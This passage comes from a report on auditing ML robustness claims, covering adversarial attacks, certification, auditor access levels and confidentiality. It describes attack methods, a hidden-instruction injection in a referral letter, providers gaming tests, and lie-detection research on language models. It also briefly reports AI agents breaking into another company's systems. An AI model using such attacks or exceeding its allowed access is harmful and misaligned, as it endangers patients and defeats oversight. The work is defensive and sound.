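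A successful attack proves that the model can fail, because anyone can run the altered input again and check the answer. An unsuccessful attack is much weaker evidence that the model is robust, since a better attack might have worked on the same image. The robust accuracy an auditor measures is therefore an upper limit on the true figure for those images, and a vulnerable model can pass the audit if the attack is weak.

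*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists three common causes of a false pass. The tester may run the attack with poor settings, such as too few steps, or try too few kinds of attack. The third cause is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless without making the model any safer. Suppose a fraud model rounds every amount to the nearest $10. Changing a payment by a cent then usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never changes the amount. The tester reports that no attack worked, even though a thief can get through by lowering the amount by $10.

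Researchers guard against these errors with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, a third searches for the nearest input that changes the model's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack became popular because its settings are fixed, it automatically checks whether each attack has converged, and its attacks are diverse.

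Even AutoAttack can overstate a model's robustness. Yu and colleagues examined a defence that adds a dummy class for every real one. In a hospital's model, "urgent" would get a partner class, "urgent-2", and the software would report both as "urgent". During training, the model learns to put attacked images in the partner class. AutoAttack only tries to move an image out of "urgent", and the easiest way to do that is to move it into "urgent-2", so the hospital still sees the right answer. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that moves the image away from both classes at once. On a public set of small photographs, it cut the measured robust accuracy of a leading defence of this kind from 58.61% to 29.52%.

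They also compared several attacks on a version that combined dummy classes with standard adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. The model and the limit were the same each time:

| Attack | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 71.72% |
| MIFPE | 63.10% |
| Projected gradient descent | 60.64% |
| AutoAttack | 56.80% |
| Adapted to the defence, 100 steps | 35.60% |
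| Adapted to the defence, 1,000 steps | 26.42% |

With a pass mark of 50%, this model would have passed four of the six tests. Writing an adapted attack requires knowing how the defence works, and Yu and colleagues observe that it often takes considerable manual effort for each new defence. A provider that keeps its defence secret from the auditor is therefore likely to get a better result than it deserves.

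An auditor can catch some mistakes in an attack with simple checks. If there is no limit on how much an attacker can change an image, the attack should succeed every time, because the attacker could swap in another patient's X-ray. If the model still gets some images right, the attack is faulty. Doubling the number of steps should make little difference to the model's accuracy. If accuracy drops sharply, the original attack stopped too early. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* provides a checklist for testers, which includes using several kinds of attack, adapting them to the defence and verifying that they have converged. A buyer with no specialist can at least ask whether the auditor followed it.

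### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the hospital's X-rays at random, applies a random change of brightness to each, and the model gets all 300 right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that failed 1% of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only 4.9% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For n trials without a failure, the corresponding limit is about 3/n.

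A one per cent limit on the failure rate may be too high. If the hospital reads 50,000 X-rays a year, that limit would allow up to 500 failures. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

A model must score somewhat above a pass mark in testing before an auditor can be confident that it meets the mark. If the hospital's claim is 85% accuracy and the auditor tests 1,000 images, the model should get about 870 right before the auditor can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is above 85%. If it gets exactly 850 right, its true accuracy could easily be slightly below 85%.

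All of this assumes that future cases resemble the test cases. An attacker breaks that assumption by searching for changes that make the model fail. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and each weight is either +1 or −1. If every pixel changes by one grey level in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 224 units, the square root of 50,176. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the directions so that the effects add up, which moves the score by 50,176 units. Even millions of random trials would almost certainly never move it a twentieth as far. An auditor who tests only random changes could therefore truthfully report a failure rate close to zero for a model that the attacker breaks at the first attempt.

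The thief at the bank does not know the model's weights but can learn from each attempt, and needs only one to succeed. If one random alteration in 1,000 gets a fraudulent payment through, an auditor who tries 300 of them will find none that work about 74% of the time. The 3/n rule therefore suits accidental changes. To test for deliberate attacks, the auditor has to search as an attacker would.

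### Training canaries

An average also conceals which inputs are easiest to attack. If a model keeps 90% of its answers under a limit of four grey levels, the other 10% might need all four levels to fail, or only one. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, designed an audit that looks for the weakest cases. A training canary is a training example that the auditor deliberately relabels in order to probe the finished model. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. The audit had five steps:

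1. Train a reference model on the original photographs.
2. Select the 500 training photographs that a small change seems most likely to push into another class.
3. Give each one the label of the wrong class that the reference model finds most plausible. A cat might become a "dog", though the picture stays the same.
4. Train the defended model from scratch, with the relabelled photographs in place of the originals.
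5. Take the canaries that the new model does classify by their false labels, and search for a small change that brings back the true label.

Under a widely used form of adversarial training, the model learned 337 of the 500 false labels. With a limit of 8/255, the search recovered the true label for 307 of those 337 (91.10%), and with half that limit it recovered 61.13%. A conventional attack on the same model, also limited to 8/255, succeeded on only 36.82% of the test photographs that the model had classified correctly.

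The 91.10% comes from the canary search, which turns a wrong answer planted by the auditor back into the right one. A conventional attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, which is what a criminal wants, so it would be wrong to read 91.10% as the real attack rate that the conventional test had missed. The model has also learned from thousands of correctly labelled cats, so it is not surprising that a small change to a photograph of a mislabelled cat makes it answer "cat" again. The auditor also picked these photographs because they looked fragile.

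Jung and Szyller ran a control experiment that helps separate these effects. They matched each canary with an ordinary training photograph of the same class and similar fragility, and left its label unchanged. The model still misclassified 119 of these 500 photographs as the expected wrong class. Small changes restored the right answer for 118 of the 119 (99.16%), and on average these changes were smaller than for the canaries. The fragility therefore exists without relabelling. Relabelling makes the model give the wrong answer more often, which provides more cases to test. The hospital needs to know how often an attacker could turn a right answer about a fragile photograph into a wrong one. The control cases do not show this, because they also start from a wrong answer.

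The recovery rate also depends on how the auditor plants the canaries. In another experiment, putting ten copies of each canary in the training set instead of one raised the share of false labels learned from 25.0% to 60.2%, but cut the recovery rate from 65.60% to 35.88%. The audit is more informative when used to compare training methods. Three defences had robust accuracies within three percentage points of each other, yet their recovery rates ranged from 64.29% to 91.10%. This comparison is still imperfect, because the model with the lowest recovery rate had learned 98% of its false labels, while the model with the highest had learned only 67%.

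The auditor needs the model's weights, the training data, the training procedure and permission to put false labels into the data. Each training run took between 1 hour 22 minutes and 3 hours 47 minutes on a single high-end processor, depending on the defence. The full design needs two runs, but an auditor who picks the canaries at random can skip the one that trains the reference model. These runs used CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels square. A 224 × 224 X-ray has 49 times as many pixels, so a medical model would take much longer to train.

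The audited model is also unsuitable for use, because it has learned hundreds of false labels and its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 81.16%, compared with 84.22% without canaries. A canary audit therefore tests the provider's training method, not the weights on the hospital's server. It could help a provider choose between defences before release, but a buyer cannot order one unless the provider cooperates.

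### Proving that no attack exists

Certified robustness avoids the problem of weak attacks because it is a proof about every permitted change to a particular input. One way to get such a proof is to calculate a lower bound on the model's margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score among the wrong answers. If this bound is above zero for every permitted change, no attack within the limit can succeed on that input.

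CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* introduced in 2018, calculates this bound with straight lines. A neural network alternates between weighted sums, which are already linear, and simple bent functions such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, though the paper is mainly about proving such bounds without revealing the model. For each ReLU, CROWN works out the range of numbers that could reach it and finds one straight line that stays above the ReLU over that range and another below. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the bound valid. The result is a linear function of the input, and its lowest value is easy to compute.

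A network with a single input shows how this works. Let its margin be

m(x) = ReLU(1.1 − x) + 2 ReLU(x − 0.1) − 0.96.

At x = 0 the margin is 1.1 + 0 − 0.96 = 0.14, so the answer is correct. Suppose an attacker can move x by up to 0.1 either way. Then 1.1 − x stays between 1.0 and 1.2, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second ReLU receives x − 0.1, which stays between −0.2 and 0, so it always outputs zero. The margin is therefore exactly 0.14 − x. Its lowest value, at x = 0.1, is 0.04, which is above zero, so the input is certified.

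Now let the attacker move x by up to 0.2. The first ReLU still changes nothing, but x − 0.1 now runs from −0.3 to 0.1, across the bend in the second ReLU. CROWN needs a straight line that never rises above it. The line 0.25(x − 0.1) qualifies. Substituting it gives

m(x) ≥ (1.1 − x) + 2 × 0.25(x − 0.1) − 0.96 = 0.09 − 0.5x.

At x = 0.2 this bound is −0.01, which is below zero, so the verdict is "unknown". But no attack exists, because the true margin is always positive. It falls to 0.04 at x = 0.1, then rises to 0.14 at x = 0.2, where the straight-line bound is 0.15 below it.

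With a different line, of slope 0.5, the bound is 0.04 for every x and the input is certified. The 2018 paper reports that choosing the lines adaptively for each neuron gives tighter bounds. Splitting the range at x = 0.1 and checking each half separately would also have certified the input. An "unknown" result can therefore depend as much on the tool and its settings as on the model, so the audit report should name the tool and list its settings.

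Together, certificates and attacks give a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 urgent X-rays, certifies 620, finds successful attacks on 240 and cannot settle the remaining 140. Robust accuracy on those images is then between 62% and 76%. The auditor can therefore reject the provider's claim of 85%, and could have confirmed a claim of 60%.

Auditors can choose from several tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes an annual contest in which eight teams ran their verification tools on hardware of equal cost. But even a good tool cannot certify a model whose bounds are too loose, so providers usually have to train the model for certification, which can reduce its accuracy by more than hospitals are likely to accept in exchange for a proof. In Jung and Szyller's experiments,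 a network trained with CROWN bounds classified 35.94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 84.22% for an adversarially trained network.

### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, mainly because a certificate guarantees that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A model that marked every X-ray as routine would earn a certificate for every image. An input that someone has already altered to produce a wrong answer can earn one too, and the certificate then guarantees that small changes will not restore the correct answer. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has altered a new X-ray.

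This objection is weaker in an audit than in daily use because the auditor knows the images' correct labels. For a clean, correctly classified image, a certificate rules out every attack within the limit. Certification also makes the 3/n rule more useful. If the auditor draws 300 X-rays at random and finds that all are correctly classified and certified, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 99% of future X-rays from the same source would withstand any attack within the limit. Up to 1% may still be vulnerable, and an attacker who can choose which X-ray to alter will look for those.

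Protection can vary widely from one input to another. Jung and Szyller also tried their audit on randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to an input thousands of times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of the noisy copies get the same answer, the certificate covers changes up to σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The average limit was 0.449 for ordinary photographs but only 0.061 for the canaries. No attack succeeded inside a certified limit.

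Cullen and colleagues add that many certified limits are too small to rule out attacks using changes that people cannot see, and that the attacker may not measure changes in the same way as the certificate. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9 gives a Euclidean limit of 0.32, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For a 224 × 224 X-ray, this only guarantees safety against changes of about a third of a grey level in every pixel, so an attacker who shifts every pixel by one grey level exceeds the limit. Rotating the image slightly may also exceed it. Certificates of this kind do not address backdoors or model extraction.

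A certificate may help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, which narrows the search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An auditor could follow this advice by giving the buyer the total number of certified images but not the limit for each one.

They also accept the reply that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make buyers complacent. They suggest that a small organisation might satisfy its audit requirements just by recording its certificates. They have no data on how buyers react. Still, a hospital manager who reads "certified robust" on a brochure could reasonably take it to mean that nobody can fool the model. The provider should have to print the limit, the share of images certified and the accuracy on ordinary images beside those words.

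### Payment records and language models

The methods above come mostly from research on images. The four parts of a claim, the 3/n rule and the need to adapt attacks to the defence also apply to the bank, but gradient attacks may not work there. Many fraud models are collections of decision trees, whose scores stay flat and then jump when an amount crosses a threshold. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so projected gradient descent would find nothing, and the auditor should use a search that needs only scores or decisions.

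CROWN treats every combination of values within the limits as possible, including records that the bank's software would reject. A certificate still holds, because it covers all the valid records within those limits. But if the bound falls below zero, the cause may be an impossible record, such as a loan with an impossible instalment, so the auditor has to check whether any valid record fails.

The bank has one advantage over the hospital because a thief controls only a few fields. Suppose the thief can choose among 200 merchant categories, 24 hours of the day and 50 ways of splitting the amount. That makes 240,000 combinations for each fraudulent payment, and a computer with a copy of the model can try them all. If none gets through, the auditor has proved the claim for that payment and those choices without using lines or bounds. The same test might cost too much through a hosted interface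 that charges for each query.

Language-model products are harder to audit, because an attacker who hides an instruction in a referral letter has no reason to keep it short. A guarantee that covers only small changes is therefore of little use against this attack. Cullen and colleagues mention certificates based on edit distance, the number of characters or words inserted, deleted or replaced. Such a certificate might cover a few typing errors, but a hidden paragraph would exceed its limit.

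The auditor can still test a precise claim. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest specifying the jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), the tools the model can use and the outside components it depends on. For the hospital's letter-summarising assistant, the claim could be that every allergy in a letter appears in the summary, even when the letter contains a hidden instruction to leave it out. Clinical staff can check that without knowing about machine learning. A language model may summarise the same letter differently each time, so the auditor should run each letter more than once.

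If the auditor pairs 300 randomly chosen letters with instructions drawn at random from a fixed list, and every allergy appears, the failure rate for that list is below 1%, with 95% confidence. An attacker will write an instruction that is not on the list, so the auditor should also spend time inventing new ones in response to what the assistant does. If that search finds no failures, the auditor can report the time spent and the methods tried, but cannot estimate the risk as a percentage.

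## How much access the auditor needs

Projected gradient descent and CROWN both need the model's weights. The hospital has them only in an encrypted file, and the bank does not have them at all. Unless the provider cooperates, an auditor working for either buyer has to start with weaker tests.

### The levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels, and Owotogbe and colleagues use most of the same terms for robustness audits.

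With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The hospital's auditor submits an X-ray and reads "urgent" or "routine". That is enough to measure accuracy, test the effect of random brightness changes and run a decision-based attack.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the scores behind an answer or some of the activations, the intermediate numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. Suppose the triage model also reports a score of 0.83 for "urgent". If darkening a patch of the image lowers the score to 0.79, the auditor knows the change helped the attack, even though the label stays the same. Researchers who design attacks often classify access to scores as black-box, as *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) does. The bank's auditor gets a score without extra access because the service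 the bank buys already provides one. Since people use these terms differently, an audit report should list exactly what the auditor saw.

White-box access covers the weights, all the activations and the gradients, so the auditor can use both projected gradient descent and CROWN. It also allows latent-space attacks, which alter the activations directly instead of the pixels. Casper and colleagues expect these attacks to help with faults that are hard to trigger from the input, such as backdoors. However, an altered activation may not correspond to any real X-ray, so a successful latent-space attack only points to a possible weakness. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, where the auditor can run any computation on the weights but cannot copy them. An auditor can test robustness as well this way as with a copy of the weights.

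Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the provider's own test results. An auditor may have either this access or the weights without the other. The hospital's auditor could search the training data for poisoned X-rays and read the code to see how the software shrinks each image. A description of the defence can matter as much as the weights. An auditor who had the weights of Yu and colleagues' dummy-class model, but did not know what the dummy classes were for, could easily have run only AutoAttack and overstated the model's robustness.

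### Queries in place of gradients

An auditor who can see the model's scores but not its weights can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. For a 224 × 224 image, that takes about 50,000 queries for each step of the attack, or a million for 20 steps. With the weights, the auditor can compute the exact gradient in a single backward pass. For this reason, Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones.

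Square Attack, one of the better attacks, picks a random square in the image, changes it as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if the score moves the right way, so it does not have to estimate every pixel. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), powerful score-based attacks can produce an adversarial example with dozens of queries, while decision-based attacks need thousands. An auditor who sees only labels gets no sign of progress until the label changes, and so has to search for the boundary between "urgent" and "routine" by trial and error.

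The table applies these counts to 1,000 X-rays, taking 50 queries for "dozens" and 5,000 for "thousands":

| What the auditor has | Attack | Work per X-ray | Work for 1,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Decision-based | 5,000 queries | 5 million queries |
| Scores | Score-based | 50 queries | 50,000 queries |
| Weights | Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 20 gradient calculations | 20,000 gradient calculations |
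| A similar model | Transferred from that model | 1 query to check the result | 1,000 queries |

If the hospital's server handles ten images a second, the score-based attack takes less than an hour and a half and the label-only attack takes nearly six days. If a hosted service charges one cent a query, the score-based attack would cost $500 and the label-only attack $50,000.

These attacks used to need far more queries. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reported that the most efficient ones typically needed tens or hundreds of thousands, and *BO-DBA* (2021) reported that an early label-only attack needed millions. But *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) describes fooling Google Cloud Vision, a commercial hosted image-recognition service, with a small number of queries and only the top label, so hiding the scores did not protect that service even then.

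The query counts come from research on photographs, so they are a rough guide for X-rays. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) adds that less visible changes generally need more queries. Fifty queries is therefore close to the best case, especially if the provider has trained the model to resist attack.

Scores can also mislead an auditor. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies the model's raw scores by a random number before the user sees the result. The highest score stays the highest, so the label doesn't change, but the scaling disrupts attacks that compare one score with the next. An auditor who ran only score-based attacks might pass the model, even though a label-only attack would work as well as before.

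### Attacks built on a substitute

An auditor without the weights can also attack a different model and see whether the results work on the target. For the X-ray model, this takes three steps:

1. Find a public chest X-ray model, or train a new one on images that the hospital's model has labelled.
2. Run projected gradient descent on this substitute, whose weights the auditor has.
3. Send the altered X-rays to the hospital's model and count the wrong answers.

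An auditor who develops an attack on a public model needs access to the target only to try the finished attack. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) argues that success depends on how similar the two models are. In a successful 2018 transfer attack on a chest X-ray classifier, for example, the two models shared a design.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) tested eleven image classifiers, comparing attacks transferred from a substitute model with attacks that queried the classifier directly. The strongest transferred attack reduced average accuracy to 17.7%. With 120 queries at each active step of the search, four of six score-based attacks reduced it further, to between 12.1% and 16.7%. With 60 queries, the best score-based attack reduced it only to 21.3%. A good substitute was therefore about as effective as a fairly large number of queries.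 These attacks did not keep to a fixed pixel limit, so the percentages are weak evidence about the hospital's claim, which allows changes of four grey levels.

If no similar model exists, the auditor can train a substitute on the target's answers. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) allowed 150,000 queries for this on two collections of small photographs, and the whole attack took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. A direct label-only attack using 5,000 queries per image would cover only 30 images with that many queries, while the substitute can be used for any number. X-rays would probably require more queries because they have far more pixels than those photographs. Training a substitute this way is also a form of model extraction, so the provider has reason to object.

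If the altered X-rays do not fool the target, the substitute may have been too different from it. A failed transfer is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed attack on the target itself.

### The dispute over black-box audits

In 2024, outside auditors of the most advanced AI systems could mostly only query them, and Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough. Queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can prove that a system has none. The auditor's choice of inputs also biases the result, and a provider that knows the test cases can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter rejects odd-looking images before they reach the triage model, queries alone cannot show how the model would handle such an image if one got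 past the filter.

Casper and colleagues concluded that a white-box audit finds more problems even in a system that users can only query. This is right for robustness, because an attacker may have years to search while the auditor has weeks, and gradients make up for some of that difference. But a white-box attack can exaggerate the danger to a bank. It may find a combination of amount, time and merchant that would get a fraudulent payment past the bank's model, but that no thief would find before the bank cancelled the card. The auditor should use the weights to find such combinations, and then estimate how many attempts a thief without the weights would need.

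Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. They reason that a system's outputs are unambiguous evidence about it, while documents and internal data are less conclusive. Black-box access also lets the provider keep its weights private and the auditor run the same test on any model, which helps a hospital choosing between several triage products. Cen and Alur accept that such a test cannot show whether the developer followed good practice, and that some audits need more access.

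To decide how much more, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. For the claim of 85% robust accuracy on 1,000 X-rays, if the auditor presumes the claim false, the model needs about 870 correct answers to overturn that presumption with 95% confidence. If the auditor presumes it true, the model fails only if it gets fewer than about 830 right. In the first case, the provider needs more evidence, which gives it a reason to open the model to the auditor.

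The other argument for working with less access is independence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) credits journalists, academics and civil-society groups with some of the most striking discoveries of harm from algorithms, and warns that a company can influence what its hired auditors publish. Some writers would not call the outsiders' work auditing, because they require auditors to have formal access to the system, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does.

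Providers usually set the terms of deeper access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

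*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that giving assessors employee-like access allows deeper and more flexible assessments under stronger security controls. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that embedded evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls for cooling-off periods when people move between companies and auditors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the Forum's detailed independence rules do not address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. His example is an invented evaluator, and he does not show that this hope has changed a real finding.

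The hospital could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the provider decides which auditors may see its weights, an auditor who fails the triage model may be denied access to the next version. As a precaution, the auditor can run the black-box tests first, without the provider's help, and give the hospital the results before the provider grants further access. The hospital could then tell if a later report left out a failure the auditor had already found.

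### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured what extra access is worth compared with more queries or more computing power. A small neural network, called a probe, stood in for the auditor. It received whatever the chosen level of access allowed and learned from examples with known answers. The researchers trained a probe for each combination of the three resources, 64 times over, and plotted which combinations gave equally good audits. They did this for three tasks:

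| | Estimate a fairness gap | Detect manipulated answers | Detect lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
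| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 to 3,000 for each language model |
| Computing power (parameters in the probe) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, the gap is 0.20. Goyal and colleagues trained probes, which are models that estimate this gap, on 1,155 classifiers and tested them on 253 others. Each classifier took five inputs and was trained on 5,000 synthetic records. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access beyond the classifier's outputs cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues reason that the gap is a property of the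 outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

In the second task, a dishonest developer returned the model's answer to a different input, chosen to flip the prediction while still looking plausible. The researchers trained the probes on about 1,050 classifiers and tested them on 240. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

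For the lie-detection task, the researchers used existing records of language models judging about 450 statements true or false, sometimes after being told to deceive. There were 5,000 to 5,400 replies per model. Adding one hidden layer to the probe raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe using 3,000 replies scored 0.90 with no hidden layers and 0.98 with one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 0.92 using only 100 replies. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the score.

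The resources could therefore sometimes replace one another, although nothing replaced access in the manipulation task. In the fairness task, a large probe with 100 queries did well using only predictions. In detecting lies, 30 times as many replies nearly made up for the missing hidden layer, and for one model, Mistral, could do so entirely.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra training data often lowered the score. The trade-off plots also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect worse results. However, a method the researchers did not try might achieve more with the same resources.

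### What carries over to robustness

None of the study's three tasks measures adversarial robustness. The highest level of access provided activations for the probe but not weights or gradients, so the study did not test how much weights or gradients help an attack. Some of its reasoning applies to the hospital and the bank, but its numbers do not.

Accuracy under random blur, like a fairness gap, is an average of a model's outputs. To measure it, a hospital should pay for more labelled X-rays before it negotiates for access to the model's weights.

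An auditor searching for an attack can partly replace the model's gradient with queries, but this takes the 50 or 5,000 queries per image shown in the earlier table. In practice, queries alone cannot produce a certificate for an X-ray, because there are far too many possible changes to try. For one bank payment, a thief has only 240,000 combinations to choose from, so the auditor could try them all through the hosted service. At one cent each, that would cost $2,400.

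Queries are also a poor way to find a backdoor. If the trigger is a patch of 64 pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion. An auditor who has the model's weights can search in a more directed way, but some backdoors are undetectable even then.

The manipulation result is instead about whether the provider answers the auditor with the same model it sells. An auditor who sees only labels may be unable to tell whether it does.

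### What a buyer can pass on

An auditor hired by the buyer starts with the access the buyer has bought. The hospital's auditor can run millions of X-rays through the installed model at little cost, but may see only "urgent" or "routine". The bank's auditor sees a score, but pays for each query, and the provider can monitor the queries. If a model is built into an X-ray machine, the auditor may be unable to submit altered images.

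The provider's defences can also interfere with the test. *Blacklight* (2020) proposes a defence against query-based attacks and reports that nearly all the queries in such an attack are slight variations on one input. A provider that watches for this pattern might block the auditor's account after 200 queries. The auditor would then have found no failures, but a criminal with 50 accounts might get further. The auditor should state in the report whether blocking was on and, if possible, give results with and without it. Test payments can also damage the provider's model if it is later retrained on them, so the bank should ask for a separate copy of the model for testing.

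Someone has to read the contract before any testing starts. Terms of service may forbid attack testing outright, or rule out particular tests without mentioning audits. A cap on automated queries would stop a label-only attack. A ban on reverse engineering could cover training a substitute or decrypting the hospital's model file. A ban on sharing accounts could keep the auditor out. If the fraud-scoring company rents its computers from a cloud company, the cloud company's terms may also apply.

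The buyer should get written permission that names the auditor, the tests, the number of queries and what happens to any substitute model afterwards. The buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs the purchase contract. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other industries had some way to give auditors confidential information. The buyer's legal right to demand access and ways for a provider to open its model without revealing its secrets are separate questions.

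The questions a buyer is likely to ask need very different amounts of access:

| Audit question | Minimum access | Main limit on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the triage model accurate on this hospital's X-rays? | Black-box | Number of labelled images |
| Does it cope with random blur or a darker scanner? | Black-box | Applies only to the changes tested |
| Can a thief get a payment through in 50 attempts? | Black-box, including the bank's own rules | A cleverer thief may do better |
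| Does the assistant keep allergies in the summary despite hidden instructions? | Black-box | New instructions may still work |
| Can an outsider without the weights fool the triage model? | Black-box, plus a substitute if possible | A failed attack proves little |
| Does the triage model keep 85% accuracy against an attacker who has the weights? | White-box or de facto white-box, plus a description of the defence | A stronger attack may exist |
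| Is there provably no permitted change that alters the answer to this X-ray? | White-box or de facto white-box | The tool may return "unknown" |
| Does the provider's training method protect the most fragile images? | Outside-the-box, with permission to retrain using canaries | Tests the method, not the installed model |
| Did anyone poison the training data? | Outside-the-box | Well-made poison can look like ordinary data |

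## Keeping the model, the records and the tests confidential

A white-box audit of the triage model requires its weights, and the provider does not want anyone to copy them. The auditor also needs about 1,000 urgent X-rays that the provider has not seen, so that the provider cannot prepare the model for them. The hospital's patients have their own reasons to keep these X-rays private.

### What each party hides and needs

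Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, express the conflict in set notation. P_M is the information a model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E is the information an evaluator needs. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. The triage model's weights are in both. P_E is the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is the information the owner needs. If these sets also overlap, the problem is mutual, and protecting only the owner does not solve it.

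The paper is about developers of large general models, but most of its list applies to a company that sells X-ray software. The provider may want to hide the weights, the network design, the training method, the training data and the details of any defence. It may also prefer not to say which version the auditor is testing, because hiding this would let it submit a cautious version for the audit and sell a more useful one. To address this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which reveals nothing about the model.

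The auditor has to hide the tests so that the provider cannot tailor the model's behaviour to them, as Volkswagen did with its cars. Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and changed the emission controls outside the test. A model provider would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when an audit is taking place and often runs the model itself.

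A robustness auditor can be more open about its attack methods than about its test images. Projected gradient descent is a publicly known attack, and if a provider trains its model to resist it on X-rays in general, the hospital benefits. But if the provider trains on the auditor's 1,000 test X-rays, the result will be a poor guide to how the model handles the next 1,000. The provider needs to see at least some of the failures to fix them, so the auditor will need new images for the next test.

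Bucknall and colleagues consider two parties. A hospital or bank adds a third, with records that belong to neither of the others:

| Party | Wants to hide | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weights, design, training data, details of the defence | That the auditor keeps to the agreed tests and protects what it sees |
| Auditor | Test images, and any attack adapted to the model | Weights or gradients, how the defence works, which version is under test |
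| Hospital | Patients' X-rays and diagnoses | Whether the robustness claim holds |

Removing names from the X-rays helps, but an unusual implant or a rare disease can still identify a patient. Keeping the weights confidential also matters to patients at other hospitals, whose records may have been used to train the model. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital that cannot disclose the weights of its own clinical model because they may reveal health information about the people in the training data.

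Outside evaluators of proprietary models mostly send queries to a service that the owner runs, so the owner can record every test. Some developers promise certain customers to keep no data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify this. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test for AI systems, therefore used a "semi-private" set of questions for OpenAI's o3 model and held back their fully private set. The bank's auditor has the same difficulty, because every test payment goes to the provider. The hospital's auditor can run black-box tests on the hospital's own server and only has to make sure that the software does not send its logs back to the provider.

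### How audit queries leak the model

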